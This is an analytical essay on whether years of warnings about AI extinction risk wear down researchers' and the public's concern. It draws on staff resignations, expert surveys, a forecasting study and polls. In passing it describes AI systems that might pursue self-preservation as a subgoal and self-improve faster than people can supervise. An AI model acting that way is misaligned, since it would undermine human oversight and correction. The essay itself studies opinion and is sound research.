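Also in February, Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote on X, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests that he had known about the idea before it moved him. If so, he began to feel the threat while working on AI, whereas numbing would have dulled that feeling. He may not have meant extinction, however, because he went on to ask what would be left for humans to do once AI became too good at everything.

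Pham later left OpenAI and returned to Vietnam. SBS reports that he spoke of the toll of building something extremely intelligent, and called the deterioration of mental health real, miserable, frightening and dangerous. Of the three departures, his looks the most like a case of exhaustion, judging only by his own words. He doesn't mention the odds of a catastrophe in those remarks, so we can't tell whether his view of the danger had changed since February.

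#### Jacob Coxon's protest

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Fortune (2026) quotes his charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to win would force it to cut corners. His departure was a moral and political protest, and he did not attribute it to exhaustion.

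Coxon still expressed strong concern after he left. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity. He gave no number, and one listener could take "a strong chance" to mean 20% while another took it to mean 60%. In International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he says that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that the danger would come from a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

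When Coxon resigned, he gave up pretraining research, which makes models more capable and which he believed was adding to the danger. He then warned about the danger in interviews and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. His resignation was therefore not disengagement in the sense of thinking, saying or doing less about the threat. But International Business Times Australia reports that he had at first decided only to leave. If he had left silently, his colleagues might have thought he had lost interest.

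He also accused many people at OpenAI of not having "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Lifton might have called this numbing, but they may think the danger is smaller than Coxon does. Coxon said some executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words in public had told him privately that they were afraid. We have only his account of these conversations, though climate scientists had similar reasons to appear calmer than they felt.

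The public did not seem too tired of AI warnings to notice his. Mint reports that his post had more than 125 million views. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk, which company leaders increased by calling for a slowdown. However, people can read a post without believing it, and it is easier to attract attention for a week than for a year.

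Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He still worked there when he wrote this, and said Anthropic was trying its best. The two men seem to disagree mainly about whether working at Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely. Similarly, the antinuclear activists and survivalists of the 1980s both expected a war but disagreed about what to do.

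## Do estimates of AI catastrophe fall as people stay immersed?

There is little sign that people lower their estimates of AI catastrophe because years of warnings have worn them out. Those who know the arguments well tend to be at least as concerned as those who don't. When eleven concerned experts spent two months debating the subject in 2023, six lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they lowered them because policymakers and the public had begun to respond. The evidence is thin, and much of it compares different people instead of following the same people over time.

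### Are the best informed more concerned?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew some of the main ideas in AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Experts who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, which would account for only about 5% of the differences in their answers. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether they thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, perhaps because 77% agreed that they should.

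Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. But about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship. They knew the vocabulary from their work, and many had presumably chosen that work because they were worried about AI. A few such people could produce much of a correlation this weak.

Field also tested exposure more directly, by having participants rate their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short text. Three of the four texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that avoided existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also lasted only five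 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ten years in the field.

Students show a similar pattern. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree.

All of this could happen without anyone changing their estimate. Suppose 100 researchers read one article about AI catastrophe. Twenty of them put the risk at 30% and keep reading about it for years, while the other 80 put it at 5% and read no more. A survey ten years later would show much higher estimates among the researchers who had read more, even though reading had not raised them. Their estimates would still be much higher if reading had lowered them from 30% to 20%. Comparisons between people can therefore hide a fall in individuals' estimates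 over time.

The same difficulty applies to people who work on the danger full-time. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies to two questions sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The median answer was 20% for the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for the chance that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. These outcomes are much broader than extinction. One respondent who answered 50% to the second question thought a narrower reading would lower that to about 15%.

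In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% on a question close to the first one. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field, but also that his prediction may have been wrong. If estimates did fall, veterans might have become less pessimistic, or more optimistic people might have joined them. We can't tell which, because the 2017 figure was one person's guess about his colleagues.

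### Researchers' 5% and their everyday worries

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much broader set of AI researchers, some of whom gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

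Earlier surveys also found a median of 5%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) both quote that figure for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. So the typical answer seems to have changed little as AI catastrophe went from a specialist worry to front-page news, though constant exposure might have been expected to raise or lower it.

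But the surveys sampled different people, the wording changed, and the field grew rapidly. The median is also insensitive to changes among the higher estimates. The mean in 2023 was more than three times the median, so a minority must have given much higher estimates. They could all have doubled or halved their answers, and the median would still have been 5% as long as those answers stayed above 5%.

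Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. More answers mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values and stay under human control. Even if we add the answers about advanced AI and human disempowerment, the total is at most about 10%.

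The title of Karanam's article goes too far in claiming that the survey suggests AI researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily name misinformation, which she sees every day, as her biggest worry. Similarly, American teenagers in the 1980s often said they worried about nuclear war when it was on a list, but few brought it up themselves.

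Experts pick extreme dangers more often when they choose from a list. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their top three concerns for the next five years from 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities made the top three for 21.6% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choices. The format clearly matters, although we can't compare the percentages directly with UCL's because the categories and the number of choices differ.

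The UCL answers contain one hint of irritation with apocalyptic talk. Hype worried 5.1% of researchers, more than existential risk did, and one of them complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". This might be apocalypse fatigue, but the hype category also covers inflated claims about what AI can do, and people can dislike apocalyptic talk the first time they hear it.

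### One evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger from AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, which lasted about an hour, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

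Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The change depended on how much people had heard about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
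| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' average fell only because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. The smaller changes among well-informed people are harder to dismiss. They resemble habituation, but they may also be reasonable, because people shouldn't raise their estimates each time they hear the same argument. A well-informed person who doesn't change her estimate after a talk may be responding as sensibly as a newcomer who changes hers by 12 points.

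People's estimates before the event are a better test of the effect of immersion. If years of reading lowered estimates, the people most familiar with the subject should have started lower, but familiarity had no significant correlation with these initial estimates. This is some evidence against a large effect, although long-time readers who had stopped believing in the danger may well have stayed at home.

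Forty people filled in the first survey but not the second, and we don't know how many of them left because they disliked the argument. If many did, the talk would look more persuasive than it was. People who stayed may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the polls were anonymous.

### Eight weeks of argument

A more demanding study grew out of a disagreement in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts gave much higher probabilities of extinction from AI than *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. One participant later wrote that his team had seemed to become less engaged as the tournament went on, with fewer comments and messages.

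*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They read background material, debated online and met people from the other side on video calls. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

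| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics' reading included a long series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. By the end, five sceptics had raised their estimates and four had lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly but their mean fell, so there is no clear trend.

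At the end of the project each group could summarise the other's case well, which suggests that the sceptics had engaged with the arguments. Many sceptics also thought that their own low estimates were worryingly high. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A low estimate therefore doesn't show that someone is unconcerned, and people who give high estimates may still do nothing.

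The fall in the concerned group is more relevant to fatigue, but the participants' explanations count against fatigue as the cause. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited how governments, the public or leading figures in the field had responded to AI risk. One of these three lowered theirs from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public awareness seemed to make it more likely that people would coordinate to slow or stop research. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and a fifth had come to think AI more likely to take control than to wipe humanity out or cause its collapse. The sixth gave no reason.

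The people who lowered their estimates because the public had begun to take the risk seriously were responding to the success of the warnings, whereas the original theory of apocalypse fatigue describes people who come to distrust them. In both cases the average estimate falls after a period of loud warnings, so someone who looked only at the numbers could mistake one for the other.

People don't always know why they changed their minds, and someone who had grown tired of the subject might sincerely credit a new regulation. But OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were in fact beginning to respond. The concerned participants were also spending their time with sceptics, so the project tested what happens when worried people hear counterarguments rather than more warnings. They were already immersed before the project began, and nobody had recorded what they thought when they first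 encountered the subject. Eight weeks is also a short time compared with a career.

#### Reasons to keep the number high

People who work on a danger also have reasons not to lower their estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that safety researchers may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The reader argued that superforecasters had less to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3% instead of one in a thousand.

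If this reader is right, immersion could push a researcher's estimate in two directions. Duller fear might lower it while her salary, friends and sense of purpose keep it up, so she might say 20% for ten years. The steady estimate would then hide both effects. It is hard to know how strong either one is, but we shouldn't assume that every bias caused by long exposure leads to complacency.

### Has the public become less concerned?

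The public has heard warnings about AI for less time than warnings about nuclear war, but the AI warnings have been prominent. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether dramatic headlines divert attention from problems that AI is already causing. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

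People were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, awareness of present threats "persists even when people are confronted with apocalyptic warnings". If people had a finite pool of worry, the catastrophic headlines should have displaced some of their concern about immediate harms. But an online survey in which people read a few headlines can't show whether they would tire of them after several years.

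Polls cover a longer period. The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Date | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
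| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known and hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It has stayed almost level since, with small changes that are about what sampling error would produce. If the public had tired of warnings about AI, concern should have fallen during those three years.

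However, concern might have stayed level because new alarming events kept offsetting people's fatigue. The question is also about AI in daily life, so respondents could be thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or a global catastrophe. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and Pew Research Center found that their share rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The concern question measures something close to worry, and doesn't show how likely people think a catastrophe is.

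Some campaigners think warnings of extinction have failed for a different reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages centred on existential risk have not produced "sustained mobilization", partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, most of the public never engaged much with extinction, so fatigue had little engagement to reduce. People may also have believed the warnings but seen nothing useful to do.

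### How averages move when nobody changes their mind

Drop-out can move a group's average estimate in either direction, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 people who work on AI risk put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and another 50 put it at 5%. The average among those still in the field will fall if more of the first group leave, and rise if more of the second group do.

| Who leaves | Mean of those who remain | Median of those who remain |
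| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Twenty who say 30% | 14.4% | 5% |
| Twenty who say 5% | 20.6% | 30% |
| Twenty of each | 17.5% | 17.5% |

If the departures come from the more worried half, the mean becomes (30 × 30% + 50 × 5%) ÷ 80, or 14.4%. If they come from the less worried half, it becomes (50 × 30% + 30 × 5%) ÷ 80, or 20.6%. The last row shows that even a high drop-out rate does not distort the average if people leave at the same rate whatever they believe. The median moves much further than the mean in this example because there are only two opinions. Real groups have a wider spread, but drop-out could still distort surveys of AI risk, whose headline figures are usually medians.

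Either the more worried or the less worried people might leave first. The most worried could burn out, and some people have resigned in protest. But someone who puts the risk at 5% may decide that her talents would be more useful elsewhere. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes a process like the second, in which doubters leave a group and its average belief becomes more extreme. He compares this to a gas cooling as its most energetic atoms escape.

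New arrivals can lower a field's average estimate of risk, just as departures can. If a field that began with 50 very worried people hires 200 who are moderately worried, the average will fall even though nobody has become less worried. This could explain some or all of the gap between Bensinger's 2017 prediction and his 2021 results.

Departures may also change the minds of those who stay. Rosenberg and colleagues found that for both the sceptics and the concerned, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their views about AI risk. They thought this was probably because people expect their peers to have good reasons for changing their minds. If the doubters leave, the remaining members hear fewer reasons for doubt, and their own estimates may rise.

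### Following the people who leave

A better study would use a *panel*, recruiting people when they start working on AI risk and questioning them every year, even if they leave the field. Suppose that in the group of 100 above, twenty of the more worried people leave, and the thirty who stay lower their estimates from 30% to 25%. The average among those still in the field would be 12.5%, 5 percentage points below the original figure.

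Departures account for 3.1 of the 5 points, and changed answers among those who stayed account for the other 1.9. In a survey of current staff, all 5 points would look like people changing their minds. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing each remaining person's new answer with their earlier one.

This still leaves out the people who left. If they continue to say 30%, the average for the original 100 has fallen from 17.5% to 16%, a drop of 1.5 points. If they now say 5%, it has fallen to 11%, a drop of 6.5 points. Following the leavers could therefore make the fall look less than a third as large as it did in the survey of current staff, or make it look larger.

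Some existing surveys could provide part of this information. Pew Research Center drew everyone in its 2026 poll from a standing panel, so in principle it could compare the answers of members who were asked the same question in different years. Pew's steady 52% may hide many people who grew calmer and about as many who grew more worried.

A study that repeatedly surveys the same people about AI risk would have to record their estimates, worry and engagement separately. The questions should cover a period of constant length, such as the next ten years, so that estimates don't fall merely because a deadline is closer. Participants should also explain any change, since a fall after a new treaty may be as reasonable as one after decades of survival. It would help to survey people outside the field who read the same news. If both groups' estimates fell by the same amount, events would be a more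 likely cause than immersion.

Researchers would need participants' personal email addresses, because work accounts close when people resign. They might also have to pay for answers from former staff who would rather not think about the subject again. They would have to keep answers confidential from employers. Otherwise, a safety researcher who had come to think the danger was small might keep giving her old estimate until she found another job.
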